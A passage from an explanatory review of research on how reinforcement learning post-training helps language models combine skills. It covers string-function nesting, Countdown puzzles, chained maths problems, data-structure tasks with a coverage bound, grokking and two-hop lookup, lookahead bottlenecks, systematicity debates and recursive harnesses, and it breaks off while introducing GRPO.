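Some of the string results are clearer evidence of composition than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) points out that studies sometimes conflate compositional generalisation with length generalisation, which is success on longer problems of a familiar kind. The 64% on new pairs is the clearer evidence, because those problems were no longer than the practice problems. The gains on three and four functions also required the model to work through longer problems, which is closer to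 exploratory generalisation.

### From strings to arithmetic

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether practice at combining string functions helps with a different task, Countdown. The solver combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target, using each number at most once. For example, given 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, a solution is 95 + 18 − 14. The researchers treated solving two-number problems, the simplest kind, as the basic skill.

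No model received reinforcement learning on Countdown. The models differed in which basic skills they learned in the first stage and what they practised on strings in the second.

| Basic skills learned first | Reinforcement learning on strings | Countdown, three numbers | Countdown, four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings and Countdown | None | About 17% | Near 0% |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions | About 20% | Near 0% |
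| Strings and Countdown | Single functions and pairs | 35% | About 6% |
| Strings only | Single functions and pairs | Near 0% | Near 0% |

Practice on string pairs doubled the score on three-number problems, but only for a model that already had the basic Countdown skill. In the control (second row), reinforcement learning on strings without pairs added only about three points.

Yuan and colleagues describe what transferred as a meta-skill for composition. That is possible, but Countdown involves trying combinations and checking the totals, not nesting functions. Practice on string pairs may have taught a more ordinary habit that helps with both tasks, such as continuing until the model has dealt with every part of the problem. The experiment measured only accuracy on Countdown, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

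### Chaining ordinary mathematics problems

In *Composition-RL* (February 2026), Xu, Bai and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary mathematics. They started from a limitation of GRPO, which gives a model nothing to learn from when its rollouts on a problem all succeed or all fail. When they trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 12,000 mathematics problems, it was soon solving about 75% of them in every rollout, which left only about 3,000 it could still learn from.

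Their remedy was to make harder problems by linking easy ones. In one example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The values are 5 and 2, so the sum, X, is 7. The second problem asks the solver to simplify

2((5p + 1) − 2p · 4) + (4 − 1 ÷ 3)(6p − 9).

The composed problem replaces the first 1 in this expression with Y and defines Y as X − 6. The answer is still 16p − 31, but the solver can't reach it without first finding X. A solver who overlooks n = 2 gets X = 5 and Y = −1, and therefore answers 16p − 35.

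Xu and colleagues trained models of four sizes on chains of two problems and tested them on chains of three. They trained comparison models on the original problems for the same number of updates.

| Model size (parameters) | Chains of three, after training on single problems | Chains of three, after training on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
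| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

(The largest model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which may be why it scored below the 14-billion-parameter model.)

These gains are large, but the models improved less at combining skills than the scores suggest, because improvements on single problems compound across a chain of three. A model that solves each problem independently with probability p solves all three with probability p³. An increase in p from 74% to 89% is enough to raise the score from 40% to 69%, even if the model gets no better at linking problems.

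Some of the gain probably did come this way, because the models also improved on ordinary tests. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 28.1% to 31.4% for the smallest model and from 29.2% to 39.7% for the largest. In a preliminary comparison, Xu and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after another group trained it with reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. Its score rose by 2.3 points on a set of single problems and by 6.6 points on chained versions of them. So training on ordinary problems can improve performance on chained ones, at least when the links are simple.

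Linking the problems still mattered for training. The smallest model averaged 30.3% on the benchmarks after training on 12,000 chained problems, compared with 28.1% after training on the originals. It averaged 24.8% when the researchers placed the same pairs of problems side by side without linking them, and 28.0% when they supplied the intermediate value so the model didn't have to work it out.

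Xu and colleagues think the link makes rewarding the final answer a way to check the first half of the work too. Only 0.43% of the rollouts they analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate value. They got their best result with the smallest model, 36.4%, by moving from single problems to chains of two and then three, although this also involved more training. Going straight to chains of three worked slightly worse than going straight to chains of two.

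OMEGA would not count these chains as compositional problems, because solving one problem and then the other is enough. *Composition-RL* is therefore good evidence that models can learn to carry results through a longer solution, but not evidence about problems like finding the GCD of two polynomials, where the solver has to adapt one of the skills.

### Practice on the whole helps with the parts

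He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared the two directions of transfer in September 2026. They represent a task as a graph in which each step points to the later steps that need its result. This gives three levels of composition:

- Level I is a chain that repeats one skill, such as ten insertions into a list.
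- Level II is a chain that switches between skills, such as insertions mixed with deletions.
- Level III is a graph that branches and merges, so that a step may need results from several earlier branches.

The tasks come from data structures, the standard ways of organising data in a program. Each problem gives the model an array and either one operation to perform, which tests a single skill, or several to perform in sequence, which tests whether it can combine skills. Starting from [1, 2, 3], the model might have to insert 4 at position 2, delete position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from zero, the array becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. The reward depends only on the final array.

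For Level III, the model builds a segment tree, which repeatedly splits a list in half and stores a summary of each piece. Each summary includes the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers. In the list 2, −1, 3, −5, the best run in the left half sums to 2 and the best in the right half sums to 3, but the best run overall is 2, −1, 3, which crosses the middle and sums to 4. To find it, the model has to add the best sum that ends at the middle to the best sum that starts there. It may have worked out the left half many lines earlier.

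He et al. trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on composed tasks, for the same number of steps. The training problems ranged in size from 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to 30. Training on single operations often improved performance on them but did little for composed tasks. Training on composed tasks improved performance on those tasks and generally preserved or improved performance on single operations.

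The difference was largest at Level III. All the copies were nearly perfect at the separate operations, but the performance of the copy trained on those operations fell to near zero as the trees grew. The copy trained on whole trees did much better, although it also declined steeply. The same asymmetry appeared in two other models at Level II, and in a small pilot where a model had to call software tools.

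Two less interesting reasons also predict some asymmetry. First, a task with ten operations contains ten times as much practice as a task with one, so equal numbers of training steps don't mean equal practice. Second, as Xu and colleagues found, if a model is already nearly perfect at single operations, almost every group of rollouts is entirely correct, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Training on single operations at Level III must therefore have provided almost no training.

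The string experiment provides stronger evidence on this second point. Yuan and colleagues discarded problems on which the rollouts were all correct or all wrong. The model got better at single functions but still did not learn to combine them.

Composed practice also did not make up for a missing skill. He and colleagues trained a model on binary search trees, which sort numbers by sending smaller ones left and larger ones right, then tested it on k-d trees, which do something similar for points in a plane. K-d trees require splitting points along a chosen dimension, which the model had not practised. Its performance on k-d trees improved only slightly, while training directly on them helped much more. Gains were also modest when the researchers presented familiar tasks as stories about patients booking appointments or spaceships travelling between planets.

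### Why skill at the parts is no guarantee

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on how often a composed task can fail. Suppose the task has T steps. Call what the model faces at each step a context, meaning the skill needed and its input, such as "delete 2 from this tree". Let q(c) be the share of single-skill practice devoted to context c, and let e(c) be the probability that the model gets that context wrong. The model's average error in practice, the atomic error, is then

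ε = Σ q(c) · e(c),

where the sum runs over all contexts.

Composed tasks may present contexts in different proportions. Let μₜ(c) be the probability that step t presents context c, given that the model has made no mistake so far. The probability of a first mistake at step t is then at most Σ μₜ(c) · e(c). A task can fail only if there is a first mistake somewhere, so adding up the steps gives

Pr(failure) ≤ Σ [μ₁(c) + … + μ_T(c)] · e(c).

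The bracket is the number of times a correct solution is expected to meet context c. Dividing it by q(c) shows how heavily the composed task relies on that context compared with practice. The largest value of this ratio over all contexts is the coverage factor, C_T(q). Replacing every ratio with the largest one gives the bound:

Pr(failure) ≤ C_T(q) · ε.

The coverage factor is at least T if the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake. The probabilities at each step add up to 1, so over T steps they add up to T, while the practice shares add up to only 1. At least one ratio must therefore be T or more. The factor equals T only when practice presents contexts in the same proportions as the composed task.

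With an atomic error of 1%, a task of 20 steps and perfectly matched practice, the bound on the failure rate is 20 × 1% = 20%. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the actual failure rate is close to this bound, at 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Now suppose practice matches the tasks less well. One context, perhaps deletion from a very lopsided tree, comes up once in every 20-step task but makes up only 1% of practice. Its ratio is 1/0.01 = 100, so with an atomic error of 1% the bound is at least 100 × 1% = 100%, which is useless because no probability exceeds 100%. A model that always failed in that context and got everything else right would have an atomic error of only 1%, but it would fail every composed task. He and colleagues use a similar example to prove that a low atomic error alone can't guarantee success on tasks of every length.

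Each level of composition makes the bound weaker. At Level I, this is mainly because of the number of steps. At Level II, switching between skills can produce inputs that are rare in single-skill practice, which raises the coverage factor. At Level III, the model may have two branches ready to work on and must choose between them. Single-skill practice never includes this choice, so q(c) is zero and the bound does not apply.

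In the other direction, if a mistake on the first step always ruins the task, the model can't get the first step wrong more often than it fails the whole task. A model that fails 10% of composed tasks therefore makes first-step mistakes on at most 10% of them. The same bound, with no factor of T, applies to separate single-skill problems if composed tasks begin with the same contexts in the same proportions. The guarantee is weak when the model fails most of its composed tasks, as small models often do.

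All of this limits what success on the parts can guarantee, but it doesn't predict that a model will fail. DELTA's model did well on combined scenes after practising single features, which would have been possible even with a large coverage factor. The bound also assumes that the model is no more likely to get a step wrong inside a long problem than when the step appears alone, which He and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic.

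The string results suggest how optimistic it can be to predict errors on combined problems from errors on single functions. The model's error rate on single functions was about 10%, so with well-matched practice it should have failed at most 30% of the three-function problems. It failed nearly all of them. Unfamiliar intermediate strings may account for some of these failures, but most of the wrong answers ignored or misread the composition. The model had learned to apply a function when a problem contained only one, but often did not recognise that a nested problem required it to apply functions several times.

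### Can reward start composition from nothing?

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Select and Improve* (June 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Each problem replaces the eleven numbers with scrambled symbols, so the model can't rely on the ordinary arithmetic it learned in pretraining. In some problems the model has to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it is given the result and has to find the starting number.

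Each composed problem links several simpler ones. In one example, the solver must first find the number that gives 5 when multiplied by 5, which is 1. The solver must then find the number that gives 1 when the previous answer is added to it, so the final answer is 0.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to prepare two versions of the model. They trained both on worked solutions to separate problems, and one also on solutions to two-part problems. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. Only the version trained on two-part solutions improved, and it improved substantially. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning extends composition to harder cases but does not create it. They note that this is in tension with the string experiment, where reward on pairs was enough to produce composition.

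The small size of their model can't be the whole explanation. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used reward to train another Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters to combine skills. Using invented biographies, they taught the model to recall facts it had memorised and to find facts in a text supplied with the question. The composed questions needed both skills. For example, the model might have to give the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor by finding the editor's name in the text and recalling the rest.

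After fine-tuning on the separate skills, the model answered 24–35% of composed questions, depending on how unfamiliar they were. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 composed questions then nearly doubled its scores. Before reinforcement learning, most of its mistakes were in using the supplied text, near the start of a solution. Afterwards, most were failures of memory near the end. Similarly, the model in the string experiment learned to put the steps together and then failed mainly on individual steps.

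The models' starting scores may partly explain why the results differ. A model that already answers 28% of composed questions will fail all eight attempts at a typical question only 0.72⁸, or about 7%, of the time, so reinforcement learning has successes to reinforce. At a 1% success rate, all eight attempts fail about 92% of the time. Yuan and colleagues also started with pairs, which their model could already solve sometimes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems that had at least three parts, and used groups of eight rollouts where Yuan and colleagues used 16.

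This agrees with the experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), where reinforcement learning extended what a model could do only when the practice problems were at the "edge of competence", meaning difficult but not out of reach.

Lucky guesses may have been another obstacle in the arithmetic experiment. The answer is always one of eleven symbols, so a model that guesses is right about 9% of the time, and at least one of eight guesses is right 53% of the time. Training would then often reward solutions that didn't combine any skills. A model is very unlikely to guess the answer to a string problem, so a correct answer there is much better evidence that the working was correct. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would explain why a model could receive rewards and learn nothing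 useful from them.

Occasional success on composed questions is not enough on its own for reinforcement learning to improve a model, however. Cheng, Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a small number of composed solutions without first teaching the separate skills. These models started with about the same scores on composed questions as the model that had learned the skills, but gained almost nothing from the same reinforcement learning. Teaching only one of the two skills also led to poor generalisation. These results are compatible with the arithmetic experiment, where the successful model saw separate problems as well as composed solutions. A few composed examples may help a model that already knows the separate skills, but they don't replace teaching those skills.

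*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that cover most of these cases. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a step in a solution only if the model already takes that step in some of its rollouts and those rollouts succeed more often than the ones without it. A model that never links the parts of a solution doesn't meet the first condition. Frequent lucky guesses make the second harder to meet, because they let more rollouts succeed without the step.

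Kong and colleagues also reused the string functions to fine-tune a model on solutions with three nested functions. They then gave copies of the model 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or three-function problems. On new problems with four functions, the fine-tuned model scored 4.8%. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised the score to 14.8%, and reinforcement learning on three-function problems raised it to 42.6%. Fine-tuning on composed examples was therefore not enough without reinforcement learning on composed problems.

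The choice of examples also mattered. When Kong and colleagues left four functions out of the fine-tuning data, accuracy on new three-function problems after reinforcement learning was 36%, compared with 55% when the data included every function. The reinforcement learning used all the functions in both cases. Results were best when fine-tuning covered all the skills and reinforcement learning then used different combinations of them.

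On balance, the evidence is against a strict rule that a model must see composed solutions before it can learn from reward to combine skills. In both the string and the biography experiments, models learned to do so without that step. But both models could already solve some composed problems at the start, and nested function calls are common in pretraining code. A more direct test would take the arithmetic model that had seen no composed solutions and start its reinforcement learning on two-part problems, with answers too varied to guess. If it still learned nothing, the case that models need examples first would be much stronger.

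## How a network reuses its parts, and which combinations defeat it

To solve a problem that combines skills, a model has to recognise which skills apply, carry the result of one into the next, and track which steps remain. It can fail at any of these even if it performs each skill well on its own. In the string experiment, for example, the model that had practised only single functions often applied one function and ignored the rest.

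*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar failures with skills that models had to learn from the prompt. The researchers gave 12 open models, mostly from the Llama family, examples of operations marked by symbols. An asterisk before two words means "replace each with its opposite", so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words means "swap them", so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". "* Rich Humble #" combines both operations, so the correct answer is "Proud Poor".

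More examples of the combined operation helped, but more examples of the separate operations usually made the models worse at the combination. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models tended to match the question to whichever kind of example was common in the prompt and perform only that operation. Adding worked steps to the combined examples didn't reliably help either, because the models sometimes matched an operation to the wrong step. Rewriting each single-operation example as a two-step example did help, with a symbol in place of the missing step, which showed the model where the operation belonged.

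These were mostly older models, and the symbols had no prior meaning for them, so the results may not carry over to skills a model has trained on extensively. However, the models could already give the opposite of "dry" when asked in plain words, so they had the skill but did not recognise that the problem required it.

### Why the second lookup fails

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Suppose a model is asked when Barack Obama's wife was born. To answer immediately, it has to find "Michelle" and then her birth year in one pass through the layers. If it writes "Michelle" first, it can start again from the first layer with that name as an ordinary input, and only has to answer a familiar one-step question. Writing out intermediate steps like this, called a chain of thought, turns one hard computation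 into several easier ones.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied what happens without the written step. They trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts about 2,000 invented entities, with 20 facts for each. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-step questions used only 95% of the facts.

The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point, it could answer at most 9% of new two-step questions built from the 95% of facts that its training questions had combined. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them, a delayed generalisation known as grokking. It still scored zero after two million steps on questions built from the other 5% of facts, which it had only seen alone.

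To find the reason, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity at one point in the network with activity from a different input and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of any fact used in the second step, and they acquire one only if the fact was used that way during training. If Michelle's birth year wasn't, the network identifies her only after the computation has passed the layers that store it.

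A comparison task supports this explanation. When the network had to determine which of two people was older, it succeeded even with facts that had appeared in training only on their own. Both lookups happen in parallel in the lower layers, so neither has to finish before the other starts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that their network eventually answered two-step questions correctly when only the first fact was new to such questions, but failed whenever the second fact was new to them. They fixed this by running the first pass's output through the same layers again, so that the second lookup could use the same stored facts as the first.

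This repair, known as a looped architecture, has limits. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested a looped transformer on questions whose intermediate entity had not appeared in any two-step training question, and it answered almost none of them. This test is probably stricter than the earlier study's, which set aside individual facts, so most of its entities would still have served as intermediate steps in other questions. Two of the paper's three new designs answered these questions almost perfectly by converting the intermediate entity back into the form of an input token before the second pass. Writing out the entity's name has much the same effect. But the designs succeeded only when the network was trained to predict just the answer. When it was trained on every token, as language models are, accuracy rose and then declined.

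Large language models may not perform one lookup in lower layers and the next in higher layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that information for a later step can appear in earlier layers than information for the step before it, apparently because the surrounding context triggers it before the chain reaches that step. The account of grokking is also disputed. Wang and colleagues thought the network mostly memorised answers before it grokked. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied a network that shares parameters across layers and found that the reasoning path already existed before grokking, which then connected memorised facts to it.

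Even so, the basic difficulty persists at a larger scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) pretrained models of up to eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Each test prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. The best transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. All the facts were in the prompt, so missing knowledge can't explain the result.

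### How much a network can learn by substitution

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) worked out how many examples a network needs to learn to combine its parts through one way of learning, which they call pattern matching.

In one kind of task, the first two of three input symbols determine a hidden intermediate value, and that value and the third symbol determine the answer. The learner is trained only on inputs and answers. If *abx* and *cdx* have the same answer in the training data, and *aby* and *cdy* do too, the learner can treat *ab* and *cd* as interchangeable. It can then predict the answer to *cdz* if *abz* was in the training data. Pattern matching can handle an input if a chain of such substitutions connects it to a training example.

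Chang and colleagues filled the lookup tables at random, so the network had no other regularity to exploit. Its accuracy stayed at chance (2% with 50 symbols) on inputs that substitution could not reach. Among the inputs that substitution could reach, it learned those supported by more shared contexts sooner. Inputs with the same intermediate value also came to have similar internal representations, which clustered more tightly where the evidence for substitution was stronger.

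The cost can be calculated. If a learner needs k shared contexts before it accepts a substitution, the number of training examples for a task with n symbols must grow roughly as

n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

For k = 2 this gives c = 2.25, and the measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols required almost five times as many examples. Making the network about 20 times larger, up to 1.5 billion parameters, did not change the exponent. Writing out the intermediate values lowered it from 2.58 to 1.76 on a three-step task, so doubling the symbols multiplied the required data by 3.4 instead of 6. When the intermediate values were written out, tasks of two, three and five steps all had nearly the same exponent.

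One kind of combination remained hard even with written steps. Suppose the route and the day determine which train you take, and the train, the day and the ticket class determine the fare. Two combinations of route and day may lead to the same train, but they aren't interchangeable, because the day also affects the fare directly. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. On a task with this structure, their network represented each intermediate value (the train) separately for each value of the input used twice (the day). It reached 96% accuracy only after extremely long training on about 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. Written steps improved its accuracy, but not to 100%, under conditions that were enough for perfect accuracy on the simpler task.

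Chang and colleagues suggest that path ambiguity may explain some of the trouble language models have with planning. That's plausible, since an early choice in a plan often affects several later steps. But their evidence comes from random tables, and real skills have regularities that a network can use. Addition, for instance, works the same way wherever it occurs in a problem, and a network that reuses one operation in several places can go beyond substitution.

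The idea of interchangeable inputs also affects how to interpret tests of composition. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that a combination is new only if its overall effect differs from that of every combination in training. For example, rotating a word's letters and then sorting them gives the same result as just sorting them. A model could pass a test of this combination by only sorting, and the researchers would record a successful composition.

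### When larger networks do better

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) got a more hopeful result in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, using mostly small feedforward networks, which are simpler than transformers. Each task combined a few modules from a fixed set. The researchers gave the network an input and a description of the combination, and tested it on combinations left out of training.

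Larger networks did better, provided that the training set covered enough combinations. The number of combinations needed for training also grew more slowly than the number possible. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate every combination with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while memorising each combination separately would take exponentially more capacity. They did not prove that training will find such a network.

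Every module had to appear in training, and the modules could not form isolated groups. If A and B occur only with each other, and so do C and D, the training data can't determine what A and C will do together. The network also did worse on rare modules. These gaps in training resemble the mismatch between practice and test that the coverage bound describes.

When the network combined modules successfully, a simple linear readout of its internal activity could identify which modules the task used. When it failed, its deeper layers often lacked that information, even if the researchers had given it an explicit list of the modules. In four image generators, the same readout accounted for between 49% and 76% of the variation across types of scene in how often they got combinations right, such as a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt. This correlation doesn't show that a clearer internal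 representation causes the success.

Chang and colleagues found no benefit from size and Redhardt and colleagues found a large one, but their tasks were very different. Chang's random tables had no structure beyond the two steps themselves. Redhardt's modules were combined by one fixed rule, and a network that has learned the rule can apply it to any of them. Mathematics and programming are probably closer to Redhardt's task.

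### Solutions as trees

The studies so far treat composition mainly as one step after another. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora examined how the arrangement of steps matters. They used Countdown, the number puzzle Yuan and colleagues used to test transfer from strings, but required each number to appear exactly once.

Any solution can be drawn as a tree. In A/B + C, the root is the addition, with the division A/B on one side and C on the other. Park and colleagues treated expressions that differ only by rearrangement, such as A + B and B + A, as one pattern, which leaves 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four. Earlier Countdown datasets contain mostly additions and subtractions, so the researchers built a training set with nearly equal numbers of puzzles for most patterns.

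After GRPO training on puzzles with three and four numbers, Qwen2.5 models of three sizes could solve many longer puzzles when given 32 attempts. Pass@32 rose from 2–8% to 68–75% on puzzles with five numbers, depending on model size, and from 2% or less to 41–45% on puzzles with six. On single attempts at six-number puzzles, average accuracy was only 10–18%.

To test composition separately from length, Park and colleagues used only puzzles with three or four numbers and removed the pattern A/B + C from the training set, along with 14 four-number patterns that contain it or reduce to it, such as A/(B + C) + D. For each pattern, they sampled 1,024 answers to each of ten test puzzles from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, before and after training.

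Before training, the model used A/B + C correctly on the puzzles built for it in 127 of 10,240 answers. Afterwards it did so in 5,631. Even before training, it had written the pattern more than a thousand times across the whole test, but nearly always on puzzles where it didn't work, so it mostly learned to tell when the pattern applied. Improvement varied by pattern. Correct uses of A/(B + C) + D rose from 0 to 619, but those of (A/B + C)/D rose only from 0 to 21.

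### The lookahead bottleneck

Now consider making 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3. The solution is

8 / (3 − 8/3) = 8 / (1/3) = 24,

which has the form A/(B − C/D). A model that writes this from left to right has to commit to dividing 8 by something before it has worked out what that something is. In a form such as (A/B − C)/D, the complicated part comes first, and the model can see its value before choosing the last operation. Park and colleagues call the difficulty of the first form a lookahead bottleneck.

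The table shows how often a four-number pattern was correct when a model gave it as its final answer.

| Main operation | Position of the three-number part | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | First | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction | None (two equal parts) | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction | Last | 73% | 76% | 86% |
| Division | First | 77% | 77% | 83% |
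| Division | None (two equal parts) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division | Last | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Patterns with two equal parts were easiest for every model, partly because their trees are shallower. Putting the complicated part last clearly hurt only the smallest model. In the larger models the difference was a few points at most, and the largest model did better on subtraction when the complicated part came last. The results also varied considerably between training runs.

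To test the lookahead explanation, Park and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model to write the operation before both of its inputs, as in div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))). The model then has to choose the operation early whichever input is complicated. The difference between the two forms mostly disappeared, as the explanation predicts. But a model of the same size trained in ordinary notation already had only a small gap by the end of training, so the new notation had little left to remove.

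When the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from supplied answers (supervised fine-tuning) instead of reward, it mastered the four-number patterns in the opposite order, starting with those that put the complicated part last. A model that copies a solution doesn't have to find the first step itself, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to happen upon the whole expression before it gets more than a small reward for correct formatting. The difficulty therefore seems to come more from searching for solutions than from the expressions themselves, although this comparison rests on a single fine-tuning run.

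Mathematical proofs show a hint of the same effect. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes computer-checked proofs, was fine-tuned on a set in which 35% of the two-part proofs had the longer part last. After reinforcement learning, the longer part came last in only 29% of the two-part proofs the model wrote, and in only 13% of those it wrote for an unrelated set of theorems. Park and colleagues had no access to the model between the two training stages, so they can't be sure that reinforcement learning caused the change.

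### From looking ahead to finding a strategy

A failure to look ahead can resemble a failure to find a new strategy, because a useful first move can look unpromising until later steps show its value. To solve the quintic in OMEGA, a solver must write x = t − 2/t before there is any sign that the terms will cancel. In Countdown, the solver must write "8 divided by" before the fraction appears.

A solver can come across that move by guessing in Countdown, which has only four operations and at most 2,304 expressions to try with four numbers. A model that keeps guessing will sometimes open with the right division, and reward can then strengthen that choice. But nobody can list the possible substitutions for a quintic in the same way, and a model that has practised testing rational roots may never propose one.

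In Countdown, a solver can also avoid looking ahead by working backwards from the target. Since 24 is 8 divided by 1/3, the solver needs to make 1/3 from the remaining 8, 3 and 3, which it can do with 3 − 8/3. A model that switches to working backwards has changed its strategy, although every step is ordinary arithmetic. So the two kinds of failure overlap. A model that plans poorly can compensate by searching more, as long as it tries the right first move. If it never tries that move, its poor planning becomes a failure to find a strategy.

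One way to distinguish these two explanations would be to give OMEGA's trained model the first step in solving the quintic, the substitution. If it could then finish the problem, it would have the skills and lack only the idea. If it still failed, the problem would lie in carrying out the plan.

### Do networks combine parts systematically?

Some cognitive scientists doubt that even the successes amount to real composition. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human thought is systematic, in that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". A system that builds thoughts out of symbols explains this, because the same parts and rule produce both sentences. Nothing in a neural network's design rules out its representing one sentence and not the other.

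In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni offered an answer to this challenge. They trained a small transformer on many artificial languages in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. It could then interpret new languages of the same kind from a few examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested this model on small variations by generating 100 new phrases in the language design that Lake and Baroni had used for evaluation and varying which words stood for which colours. The model interpreted 51 of the phrases correctly under every assignment of colours to words, and 25 incorrectly under every assignment.

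In one case, the model could interpret "blue surround blue after blue thrice" (with invented words in place of the English ones) but often failed when the first colour was different from the others. For example, "red surround blue after blue thrice" means three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. The model got this pattern right for 46% of the assignments, and for 64% when the examples were shuffled. With the original order, its accuracy was 16% when the new colour was yellow and 62% when it was green. The model had learned operations that repeat a disc two to eight times, but it could not learn to repeat one nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained it without any operation of length four, it did not reliably learn one of that length either.

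These results are strong evidence against Lake and Baroni's model. The broader conclusion that current networks of generic design don't behave systematically goes well beyond the experiments, which tested no current language model. Goodale and Mascarenhas mention that GPT-4 scored 58% on the original task, but that model is several generations old. They also didn't test people on the new phrases, so the claim that humans would do better is untested, though reasonable.

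Fodor and Pylyshyn's other objection is harder to answer with test scores. They wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic, and a network's perfect scores might still be due to its training data. Redhardt and colleagues offer part of an explanation, since their networks represented the parts of a task separately when they succeeded. But this happened only with suitable training data, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that symbolic systems don't depend on such data to be systematic.

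### Composing outside the model

Another response is to let ordinary software do the combining. A harness is a program that controls what goes into each call to a language model. In the usual design, everything the model has done so far goes back into its prompt, which gets longer and less like anything in training. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a different design, the Recursive Language Model, which keeps the full material outside the prompt. The model writes code that cuts the material into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call, and combines the answers. Each call can then be a short, familiar task even if the whole problem is not, a property the paper calls "locally in-distribution".

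Researchers trained a Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model often did better on the training tasks, but less of its improvement carried over to long ones. With the recursive harness, its scores on long tasks rose roughly in step with its scores on short ones. Some of what it learned also transferred between subjects. After practising sorting a collection of questions by type, it did better at checking a much longer collection of messages for spam, because the same way of dividing up the work suits both tasks.

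The researchers also tested whether the model could chain whole tasks. They chose 87 tasks that a trained 27-billion-parameter model solved 97.5% of the time, and linked them in sets of four, with each correct answer unlocking the next task. If the tasks were independent, the model would have completed about 90% of the sets (0.975⁴), but it completed 55%. After more training taught it to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, it completed 77.5%. Telling it to do this without the training reduced its score to 47%.

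Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab don't discuss Fodor and Pylyshyn, and their results don't refute a claim about networks without a harness. A loop in a program treats its thousandth item the same way as its first, so the harness provides a guarantee that the network lacks. Fodor and Pylyshyn might reasonably have taken this as support for their view. It matters little which part of the system does the combining if the only goal is to solve the problem.

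The network still has to decide how to divide the problem, though, which is a matter of strategy. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab tested this on eight harder benchmarks whose tasks did not directly share a structure with the short training tasks. Training raised the average score of a Qwen3.8 model in the recursive harness by only 2.4 points, to 48.5. The older Qwen3 model gained 7 points, but this only brought it level with its score without a harness. The Qwen3.8 model improved more, to 58.5, when the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 work out a suitable way to divide each kind of task and then fine-tuned Qwen3.8 on solutions that followed it.

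## Why reward reaches combinations before new ideas

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a solution only if the model already produces it sometimes. A combination of familiar skills often appears within a few dozen rollouts, but a solution that depends on a step the model almost never writes may never appear during training. This difference in probability explains much of the gap between compositional and transformative generalisation.

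### What GRPO learns from a group of attempts

GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the experiments so far, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares the G rollouts sampled for a problem by computing an advantage for each rollout i from its reward rᵢ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. A positive advantage makes each token more probable in its context, and a negative one makes it less probable.

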